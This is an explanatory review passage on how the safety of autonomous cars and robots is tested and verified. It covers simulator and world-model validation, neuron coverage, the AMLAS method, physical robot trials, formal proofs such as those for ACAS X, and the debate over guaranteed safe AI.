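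O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous scenarios when its traffic model is inaccurate. That supports using an imperfect simulator to find faults, but a failure rate estimated with one needs stronger evidence. Burton, in the University of York article, writes that engineers must validate a simulation before they use it to justify less real-world testing. They can repeat simulated scenarios on a track with a real car and a dummy vehicle, then compare the braking times and smallest gaps with those in the simulation. Road vehicle regulators have their own rules for accepting virtual tests.

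With field data, engineers can compare the failure rate in simulation with the rate on the road. In a made-up example from *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The engineers want 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 percent. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, and the confidence just reaches 95 percent.

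They then run 50,000 simulations and get a near-miss rate of 2.83 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2.69 to 2.98. That interval covers only chance variation inside the simulator. If the simulator's rate may still be off by up to 2 percentage points, the real rate could be from about 0.8 to 4.8 percent.

The comparison has very little power for crashes, because a reasonably safe car will probably have none in 500 road scenarios, and a simulator in which cars can never crash would match that record perfectly. The paper concludes that failing the comparison is good evidence of a problem, while trust in a simulator that passes must also rest on its physical models and the quality of its development. It adds that missing a real danger is more serious than simulating a crash that could never happen, since a missed danger can kill someone and an impossible crash wastes engineers' time.

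### Simulators learned from data

Some recent simulators use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. Driving companies train these networks on recorded journeys to generate camera images. *ZYT-World* (2026) explains that the driving system plans a movement, the world model generates what the cameras would then see, and the driving system plans again. When a system is tested on recorded data instead, the recording stays the same whatever the system decides, so a small early mistake cannot grow into a crash. ZYT-World generates four frames a second for seven cameras on two graphics processors.

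A world model can generate realistic images and still get the consequences of an action wrong. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that a world model trained on human driving is reliable only for actions that the human drivers took. For example, most people brake when a car cuts in closely. If the system under test keeps accelerating, the world model has to predict a situation that is rare in its training data, and it might show the gap opening as if the system had braked. When they compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, the one with better images was worse at following the commanded actions.

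They propose five levels of evidence for such simulators:

| Level | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The images are plausible and stable over time |
| L1 | Different actions lead to different outcomes |
| L2 | The outcomes are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator refuses other cases |
| L3 | Engineers can tell a simulator failure from a failure of the driving system |
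| L4 | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality, within the stated conditions |

A test result would count as safety evidence only at L4. Oefinger and colleagues tested their two models against L0, L1 and part of L2. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the levels are sufficient or in the right order.

Two papers from November 2026 provide some of the evidence that the higher levels require. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the car maker Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving software in a world model and in real vehicles. The rankings matched for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with absolute correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A simulator can also rank the versions correctly but get their failure rates wrong. For example, the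 ranking would be the same if every version crashed a tenth as often in the simulator as on the road.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks whether a simulator's images affect a driving system in the same way as real ones. When the system received a simulated version of a real camera frame, its planned position four seconds ahead typically moved by only 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99 percent of frames. These results are encouraging, but the system makes a new plan about every half second in simulation, so if the other 1 percent were spread evenly, its decision would differ about once a minute. The check also covers only how the images look, and does not show that simulated drivers react as real ones would.

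According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a simulator may have the same gaps as the system it tests. If a company trains both on the same recordings, and the recordings contain no pedestrians in rain capes, the driving system may fail to recognise one and the simulator may never generate one. Some developers also use a neural network to judge whether a run was safe, and that network needs validating too.

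### Robots

Research on robots has less to build on. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz) reviews 195 studies, selected from 10,735 found in a search of the literature up to 2022. Many gave no rigorous measure of how well their method worked, and most of the others used general measures, such as the number of failures found, rather than measures specific to robots. The review found very little evidence that the methods worked in industry and few shared benchmarks for comparing them.

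Robots also have no dataset comparable to the 400,000 recorded lane changes. The maker of the warehouse robot could record how often workers step out from behind racks in one building, but the next customer may have narrower aisles and busier shifts. World models cannot yet make up for the missing data. Oefinger and colleagues report that, on a path-planning benchmark for legged robots, the best video models scored only 0.341 out of 1, although their footage looked convincing.

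In *robustness testing*, testers deliberately give the software inputs it should never receive, such as missing messages, impossible distances or readings in the wrong order. This requires no model of normal use. Koopman and Wagner list deliberately inserting faults among the promising approaches for autonomous vehicles, according to a summary of their paper by Araujo and colleagues.

A long field trial can miss faults of this kind. Suppose the warehouse robot's distance sensor occasionally returns "not a number", a standard code for an undefined result. In most programming languages, the test "is the distance below 1.5 metres?" then returns "no", and the robot drives on. If this happens once in 10,000 hours, a field trial of 1,000 hours has a 90 percent chance of missing it, but a tester who deliberately sends the code finds the fault in one run. The tester still doesn't know how often the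 sensor will do this in service. But the maker doesn't need to know the rate to justify making the robot stop after any invalid reading, because the change is small.

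## Testing a learned component on data and in physical trials

Developers usually test a learned component on stored data before putting it in a car or robot. Suppose they give a pedestrian detector 10,000 test images, each showing one pedestrian, and it finds them all. If the images are independent, the 3/r rule applies, with images in place of hours. The developers can then claim, with 95 percent confidence in the classical sense, that the detector misses fewer than 3 pedestrians in 10,000.

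### Why the bound does not carry over to the road

The calculation is valid only if the 10,000 images are independent, but many test sets come from video, where each frame looks much like the one before. Suppose the images are 100 clips of 100 frames each. If the detector either finds or misses a pedestrian throughout a clip, the test has produced only 100 independent results, and the bound rises from about 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100. The correct bound lies between these two figures and depends on how similar the frames are.

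The test images may also differ from what the car will encounter. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence because relying on it assumes that most future data will resemble past data. If the test set contains no pedestrians in rain capes, but 2 percent of those on the car's route wear them and the detector misses half of that 2 percent, its miss rate on the road is at least 1 in 100, over 30 times the bound.

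Missing a pedestrian in one frame is usually harmless, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later. Suppose a miss becomes dangerous only when it lasts for five frames in a row. With a miss rate of 3 in 10,000 and independent frames, five straight misses would happen about twice in a billion billion encounters. If whatever hides the pedestrian in the first frame also hides them in the next four, five straight misses would happen in 3 of every 10,000 encounters. A test on separate images can't distinguish between these cases.

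In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) measured how often misses clustered in successive frames for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built and tested in a simulator. They required that, within 80 metres, no more than 3 percent of runs of five successive frames contain two or more misses. On images not used in development, the network missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrians. If the misses had been independent, about 3 of the 152,395 five-frame runs would have contained two or more, but 201 did, nearly 70 times as many. That was 0.13 percent of the runs, which is within the 3 percent limit.

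The network also misclassified some other objects as pedestrians, so the team added a second network to reject anything unlike the training images. This cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real people, which raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The share of five-frame runs with two or more misses rose to 2.3 percent, most of the 3 percent allowed.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole braking system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the detector met its requirements, but the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second to stop.

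### What neuron coverage measures

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the program usually performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, and only the numbers passing through the network change. A test with a single image can therefore run every line of code.

"DeepXplore: Automated Whitebox Testing of Deep Learning Systems" (2017) introduced a tool for testing neural networks and proposed measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The hope was that inactive neurons would point to untested behaviour, as unexecuted lines do in ordinary code.

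High neuron coverage turned out to be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100 percent, and reports that unusual inputs could still cause wrong behaviour. Researchers responded with finer measures. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that the tests reach. Others are based on combinations of neurons, or on how far a test's pattern of activity lies from those in the training data. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) lists a measure modelled on modified condition/decision coverage, which is used for critical avionics software.

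The finer measures have not proved good guides to faults either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test images with the number of faults each set exposed, and found that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* found that coverage was also a poor way to decide which tests to run first.

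A later proposal, neural coverage, drops the thresholds and measures how widely each layer's outputs vary, and how they vary together, across all the tests. Its developers reported in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) that it correlated particularly well with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute both the measure and the evidence for it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

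Their first objection is that adding tests can lower the score. The score for a single neuron is the variance of its outputs, so two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 score 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the score to 62.5, although the four tests cover more than the first two. The developers of neural coverage dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 percent. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

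The second objection applies to the evaluation of coverage measures more generally. The developers of neural coverage had assumed that a set of images altered to fool the network should score higher than a set of ordinary images. Kim and colleagues reply that a set containing only altered images may find many faults while leaving most normal situations untested. This criticism is fair, and it also means that a weak correlation with faults does not by itself make a coverage measure worthless. Kim and colleagues accept that neural coverage can help a program generate varied tests, but nobody has shown how to use a coverage score to support a claim about missed pedestrians.

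### Testing without a known right answer

For the 10,000 images, the test oracle is a set of labels, usually made by people. Errors in the labels can change the result considerably. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that diagnosed eye disease from retinal images. With no change to the network, its error count fell by 30 percent when the researchers replaced labels decided by a majority vote among three specialists with labels that the same specialists had agreed on after discussion.

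A simulator avoids this problem because it records where it has placed each pedestrian, but testers still have to define a correct detection. SMIRK's network draws a box around each person it detects. Its testers counted a detection as correct if the overlap between this box and the true one was at least half the total area the two covered. A box around only part of a pedestrian could therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would have been the right response.

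*Metamorphic testing* checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either input. If a tester mirrors a street image, a pedestrian detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. If the tester adds light rain, the detector should still mark the same people. If it no longer marks one of them, the tester has found an error, even if nobody has labelled the image.

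This method finds inconsistent answers, so it cannot find a mistake that the network makes every time. A detector that never recognises people in rain capes will pass both tests. The expected relationship also has to be true, and thick enough fog does hide a pedestrian. One image can produce many tests, but they are not independent. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of rotating a chest X-ray by up to 15 degrees, one degree at a time, and keeping its diagnosis. Rotating it in both directions gives 30 new images of the same patient.

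Another approach is to give the same image to several networks built for the same task and look for disagreements. DeepXplore alters images until similar driving networks respond differently, while also trying to raise neuron coverage. If the image has only one acceptable answer, at least one network must then be wrong. However, networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake, which this method would miss.

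### How much of the ODD a dataset covers

Testers can also measure coverage outside the network, by checking which ODD conditions appear in the data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that must recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Counting the images in each combination would reveal gaps, such as having no images of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

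One image of each combination would still be weak evidence. A tester would need 299 images of a combination, with no misses, to show with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 percent of signs in that combination. Covering every combination this way would take about 5 million images.

Testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. The six parameters of SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios have 2,430 possible combinations, which Borg and colleagues reduced to 25 tests. That is too few for the complete pairwise coverage they describe, because the six types of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them. Only one of the tests in their table has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car. Even complete pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three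 conditions at once, such as a child at dusk in fog.

ODD coverage also does not account for how often each condition occurs, so testers still have to weight the results by the operational profile, as with the warehouse robot's dim aisle.

### How AMLAS turns tests into an argument

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through its six stages for a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car.

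The first stage starts with the danger to the car and its surroundings. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and estimate how many signs the car will encounter. They then use the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to work out how often the network has to detect each sign. In the example, the network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is on the car's planned path and within 80 metres. Engineers also limit false detections to less than 1 percent of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

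In the second stage, the team translates these requirements into measures that suit a neural network. It sets a minimum of 0.90 for *mean average precision*, a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The network must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The third stage sets requirements for the data, which should be relevant to the intended use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. In the example, the team uses images from Germany for a car that will drive in the UK, so it has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones.

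The team divides its data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set, and hides the verification set from the developers so that they can't choose a network that scored well on it by chance. Suppose developers try 20 networks on the same 10,000 images, and each network misses an average of 3 pedestrians in 10,000. Each has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and the developers would naturally pick that one.

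In the fourth stage, developers train several networks, choose one using the internal test set and record their reasons. In the fifth, people independent of the developers test it on the verification set, which concentrates on difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog. They may also use mathematical proof. In an illustrative result, the score falls below 0.90 once simulated fog exceeds 0.5 on the scale used. The sixth stage involves repeating the tests on the car's own computer, which may store the network's numbers less precisely, and specifying how engineers will monitor the network in service.

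At each stage, the team fills in a template for part of the argument. The top claim is that the network satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. The templates break this claim into smaller ones until a document, such as a test report, supports each one. They also have spaces for assumptions and justifications, where the method relies most on judgement.

For the stop signs, someone has to explain why an average precision of 0.90 is enough to meet the original requirements, since a low rate of false detections can offset a high rate of missed signs in a combined score. Someone also has to decide whether 0.5 on the fog scale is thicker than any fog the car will meet. If the testers count all frames together, a network could meet the 95 percent requirement while missing one sign in twenty in every frame, and the car might drive through every one of those junctions. Paterson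 and colleagues list how to choose precise safety measures and how to justify data requirements among the method's open questions.

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK independently of the method's developers. AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence, and the resulting safety case was large even for a very restricted ODD. They also found that a simulator provides poor examples of non-pedestrians, because a scene contains only what someone puts in it. SMIRK's network had to distinguish people from simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, so its low number of false detections is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real street with statues, bins and posters.

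### Estimating performance by situation

A single miss rate for the whole ODD can hide a condition in which a detector works badly. In August 2026, Herd, Kelly and Trapp proposed in *CUBICS* estimating the miss rate separately for each situation, such as rain at night. Their method divides the ODD into situations, counts successes and failures in each, and updates a Bayesian estimate as more results arrive. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. The results can come from a network that runs in a vehicle without controlling it.

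A test of the method used a detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 road images. The detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall rate is low partly because it counts people who are far away or mostly hidden, so it doesn't mean that a car would miss a third of the pedestrians in its path. The difference between situations is more informative. The estimate for fog is 25 percent, slightly above the observed 5 in 22, because the calculation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the 22 cases are independent, the classical 95 percent interval runs from 8 to 45 percent, which is enough to show that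 the detector does worse in fog, but not how much worse. Several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image, in which case the cases are not independent and the evidence is weaker.

The starting assumption matters most where there is the least data. Changing it from very pessimistic to very optimistic moves the estimate for fog from 21.7 to 28.3 percent but barely changes the estimate for clear days. The data contained only one case of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates the detection rate for such cases at 33 percent and marks that estimate as highly uncertain. An engineer could respond by collecting more foggy images or by removing fog from the operational design domain (ODD).

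Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations grows too fast for a realistic ODD. Ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, and the 24,650 people in their data would not provide even one case for each. Broader situations contain more data but can again hide a failure, such as missing people in dark clothing at night. The method also can't account for a situation nobody included, and its estimates will be too optimistic if someone labels easy images as difficult.

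### Physical trials of general-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot policy is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and controls the robot's movements. Such policies have advanced quickly in 2025 and 2026, but they fit poorly into the methods above because no single movement is the correct label for each image, and a small early error changes what the robot sees afterwards. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS focuses mainly on networks trained on labelled examples for perception and prediction, and that other kinds of learning need further work.

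Researchers therefore test policies mainly by running the robot. A person arranges the objects, gives the instruction, judges whether the robot succeeded, and resets the scene. This is slow, so the number of trials is often small. Suppose a robot succeeds in all of 20 trials. The highest failure rate p that is consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.14. A robot that fails one time in seven could therefore quite easily produce a perfect record. With one failure in 20 trials, the upper bound is 22 percent. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 150 hours of continuous work if each takes three minutes.

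Small trials are also a poor way to compare policies. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts and another in 14, the difference may be due to chance, because two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 24 percent of the time. At the same success rates over 50 attempts each (45 and 35 successes), this probability falls to between 2 and 3 percent. The person running the trials can also favour a policy without meaning to, for example by placing the cup where it is easier to grasp.

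Some research groups have taken more care. In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute compared policies in a random order, without telling the people running the trials which policy was controlling the robot. It ran about 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, typically with 50 physical trials for each policy and task. Even 50 successes out of 50 would leave an upper bound of 5.8 percent on the failure rate. In the RoboArena project, also from 2025, evaluators at seven universities ranked seven policies through more than 600 side-by-side comparisons, choosing their own tasks and surroundings. This variety makes the ranking more relevant to ordinary use, but a ranking doesn't show how often the best policy fails.

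These evaluations mostly measure whether a robot completes its task, not whether it is safe. A trial may count as a success even if the robot strikes someone's hand before putting the cup in the sink, and dropping a sponge counts as a failure even though it hurts no one. To support a safety claim, testers would have to record dangerous contacts separately and include people in the trials, or realistic dummies where the risk is too high. Twenty such trials without a dangerous contact would still not rule out a rate of one in every seven trials.

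## Proving properties of control and decision software

If a mobile robot stops in time in all of 20 trials, it may still fail one time in seven. Its engineers can sometimes do better with a proof, because braking follows simple laws. Suppose the robot travels at v metres per second, begins to brake at most T seconds after it detects an obstacle, and then loses at least b metres per second of speed every second. It stops within

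vT + v²/(2b) metres

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, travels 0.4 metres before it starts braking and 1.0 metre while braking, so its stopping distance is 1.4 metres. The theorem is that the robot will never touch a stationary obstacle that is farther away than the stopping distance when the robot detects it.

We can prove this by comparing the distance left to the obstacle with the distance v²/(2b) that the robot still needs to stop. When the brakes engage, the robot has travelled at most vT metres, so it has more room than it needs. From then on, the distance left shrinks by v metres per second, and the distance needed shrinks at least as fast because the braking is never weaker than b. The robot therefore has room to spare until it stops. This argument covers every speed, every reaction time up to T,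 and every way the braking might vary above b, which no number of tests could do.

On a wet floor that halves its braking, the same robot needs 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 metres to stop. If it first detects a worker standing 1.8 metres away, it hits the worker at about 1.1 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes braking of at least 2 metres per second squared.

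A proof covers every case in a model, but evidence that the model fits the world has to come from measurement. A safety claim that rests on the proof is no stronger than that evidence. For example, engineers might measure braking on 300 floors chosen at random from customers' sites and find that it never falls below 2 metres per second squared. By the 3/r rule, they would then have 95 percent confidence, in the classical sense, that braking is weaker than this on fewer than 1 percent of such floors.

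### Model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis

*Model checking* determines whether a model with a finite number of states satisfies a property, usually written in temporal logic. A program explores every state that the model can reach. It either confirms that the property always holds or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps leading to a violation. A probabilistic model checker instead calculates how likely the property is to hold.

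The main limit is the number of states. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes a model of a robot that hands objects to people. One version had 15,623 states, and a laptop checked each property in under a minute once it had built the model. Two such robots working independently would have 244 million combined states. Engineers reduce the number by simplifying the model, for example by replacing a distance in metres with "near" or "far".

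*Theorem proving* works with symbols, so one proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the stopping proof does for all values that meet its assumptions. A person or an AI system supplies the steps, and a program checks that each one follows from the last. Finding the steps takes work, and if an attempt fails, the property may be false or the proof may just be hard to find.

*Reachability analysis* takes a range of starting conditions and computes every state the system could reach from them. If the robot starts at 1.8 to 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 to 2.5 metres per second squared, it stops after 1.0 to 1.4 metres, so it will not hit a wall 1.5 metres away. For more complicated motion, tools usually cannot compute the exact range, so they compute a larger one that is certain to contain it. If that larger range reached 1.6 metres, the tool would give a false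 alarm about the wall. These ranges tend to widen as the analysis covers a longer period or includes more variables.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

Researchers used adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely failures of ACAS X, the system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) applied theorem proving to the same system while the FAA was still developing it. ACAS X selects its advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", from a huge table of computer-optimised scores, which nobody can check for safety just by reading it.

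Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked the table's advice against proven safe regions instead of trying to prove the table itself correct. They built a *hybrid system* model, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as new advice. For each kind of advice, they worked out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They proved the regions correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera. A program then compared the regions with the table's advice at 648.6 billion grid points. Each comparison took only simple arithmetic because each region is a formula.

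For pilots who respond after three seconds, the comparison found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 percent of the points. At each of these, the model could not guarantee that the table's advice was safe, and other advice would have been better. The remaining 97.7 percent of points are not all safe, because at some of them no advice could prevent a near-collision. The 2.3 percent also does not measure how often pilots would get bad advice, since some grid points describe encounters that hardly ever occur.

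In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher. It is descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass about 22 seconds later with about 1,000 feet between them. The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off and passes within 67 feet of the other aircraft. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the two would meet horizontally, which the developers began improving. In another case, the aircraft are about seven seconds apart and the table gives no advice. If it advises a descent one second later, a pilot who takes three seconds to react can no longer avoid the near-collision.

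Many of the counterexamples would not end this way in flight. The model assumes that the pilot follows one piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X often corrects itself. It also assumes that both aircraft's positions are known perfectly and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend this last assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. A gap remains even within the model, because in flight ACAS X interpolates between grid points and can choose advice that isn't the best at any of the surrounding points.

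Later proofs relaxed some of these assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, included follow-up advice. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, let the other aircraft manoeuvre. They had in mind the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, which happened even though an earlier system, TCAS, had given instructions on board both. They modelled the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and proved conditions under which one pilot can always avoid the other. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft can climb or descend, because no strategy escapes an aircraft that is strictly more agile. The theorem shows that a safe manoeuvre exists, but someone would still have to check that ACAS X recommends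 it.

The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The paper's method automatically derives a safe region from the aircraft's trajectory.

### Checking what a robot decides

Many autonomous robots have a separate program, called an *agent*, that chooses what to do next, such as entering an aisle, waiting or going back to charge. In one common design, the agent stores "beliefs", such as "a person is in the aisle", and chooses its plans by explicit rules. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and colleagues describe the framework they developed to model-check such agents. It works for several agent programming languages.

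The tool AJPF checks the program that the robot will actually run (*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, 2026), so engineers do not have to show that a separate model matches the code. The check takes place before the robot goes into service, so it does not slow the robot down. AJPF can check, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal.

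Engineers could prove that the warehouse robot's agent never chooses to enter an aisle while it believes a person is there. With 20 yes-or-no beliefs, the proof would cover about a million combinations at every decision, far more than anyone would test by hand. But the proof depends on what the agent believes, so if the camera network misses a worker in a rain cape, the robot enters the aisle without violating the proven property. Such a proof can rule out bad decisions as a cause of accidents, but engineers still need separate evidence about what the robot perceives and how it moves.

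### Checking proof, simulation and experiment against one another

Webster and colleagues apply proof, simulation and physical experiment to the same task and investigate whenever the results disagree, a method they call *corroborative verification*. Their robot, BERT 2, hands an object to a person and lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, pulling on it and holding it in the right place. The target was for 95 percent of handovers to succeed, or 60 percent for a research robot.

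Probabilistic model checking first gave a success rate of almost 100 percent for the handover. The model contained no dropped objects and let the robot reread its sensors until the readings were correct. In 100 simulations the rate was only 80 percent, because the robot kept dropping the object. The real robot then picked up and carried the object 100 times, and its grip failed three times, so drops were too frequent in the simulator. Finally, 88 of 100 real handovers with ten volunteers succeeded. Of the 12 that failed, the robot did not register a gentle pull in seven, lost track of the object in three and dropped it in two.

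After corrections, the simulator gave 87.8 percent over 500 runs. The formal model took longer to fix. Entering the measured sensor error rates left its result at almost 100 percent, because a second reading could still correct the first. The result fell to 90.0 percent when the model allowed only one reading per handover, and to 88.2 percent when it also included grip failures. Adding a rare software crash, which the simulations had exposed, lowered the result to 88.0 percent.

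This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the team adjusted both models using the experimental failure rates. It does show that the failures the team had identified account for the total. If the 100 real handovers were independent, they alone give a classical 95 percent interval of 80 to 94 percent, which is enough to conclude that the robot misses its 95 percent target.

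The methods differed more on the other requirements, which the team did not try to reconcile:

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover unless the person is ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
| The robot always decides or times out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | not in the model | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
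| The hand moves slowly within 10 cm of the person | not in the model | never arose | 90 of 90 |

Only simulation exposed the software crash, which happened once in 500 runs. If the software crashes equally often on the real robot, 100 physical trials have an 82 percent chance of missing the crash. The physical trials revealed the sensor errors and showed that people come within 10 centimetres of the robot, which never happened in the simulator. Both methods found that the robot sometimes moved too fast after a reset. The formal model could not reveal this fault because it contained no speeds or distances.

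Unlike the tests with volunteers, the formal model covered every sequence of events it allowed, including those in which the person is not ready. But the 100 percent in the table depends on the assumption that the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one. Webster and colleagues set that error rate to zero because they had observed no such mistakes, but none could have occurred because every volunteer was ready. At the 5 percent rate they had first assumed, a robot that read each sensor once would release the object to roughly one in 20 people who were looking away.

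### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposed extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system would have three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. "World model" has a broader meaning here than when it refers to neural networks that generate camera images. In the stopping proof, the world model is the law of braking and the specification is that the robot never touches the obstacle. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution, but it need not describe the whole world.

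In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend that time analysing the threats directly. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades. He was extremely sceptical that it would give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

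One of the proposal's co-authors answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Supporters argue that powerful AI systems may attack infrastructure, and that an intelligent attacker will look for the cases that ordinary testing missed. A low failure rate in normal use is weak evidence of safety against such an attacker, whereas a proof covers every attack in its model. Supporters also accept guarantees weaker than a strict proof, such as a bound on the probability of harm. The argument about attackers is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not answer Hatfield-Dodds, because an attacker will also look for whatever the world model leaves out.

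Moving the problem can still be progress if the new problem is easier. Radar records can show how often aircraft fly straight, but no record could show that 648.6 billion table entries are safe. Nobody has a comparable description of a household robot's surroundings, let alone those of a general-purpose AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but concedes that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". It also notes that a physicist could write verifiable code for steering a rocket, but not for the way they recognise their own mother. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that verification tools can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned model,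 but the combined system is still a proposal.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about software now take much less work to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to the leading models of late 2025. Language models suit this work because the proof checker rejects every wrong step they propose, so their mistakes do little harm.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, for example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the program. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to read the proof, because a proof checker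 had checked it.

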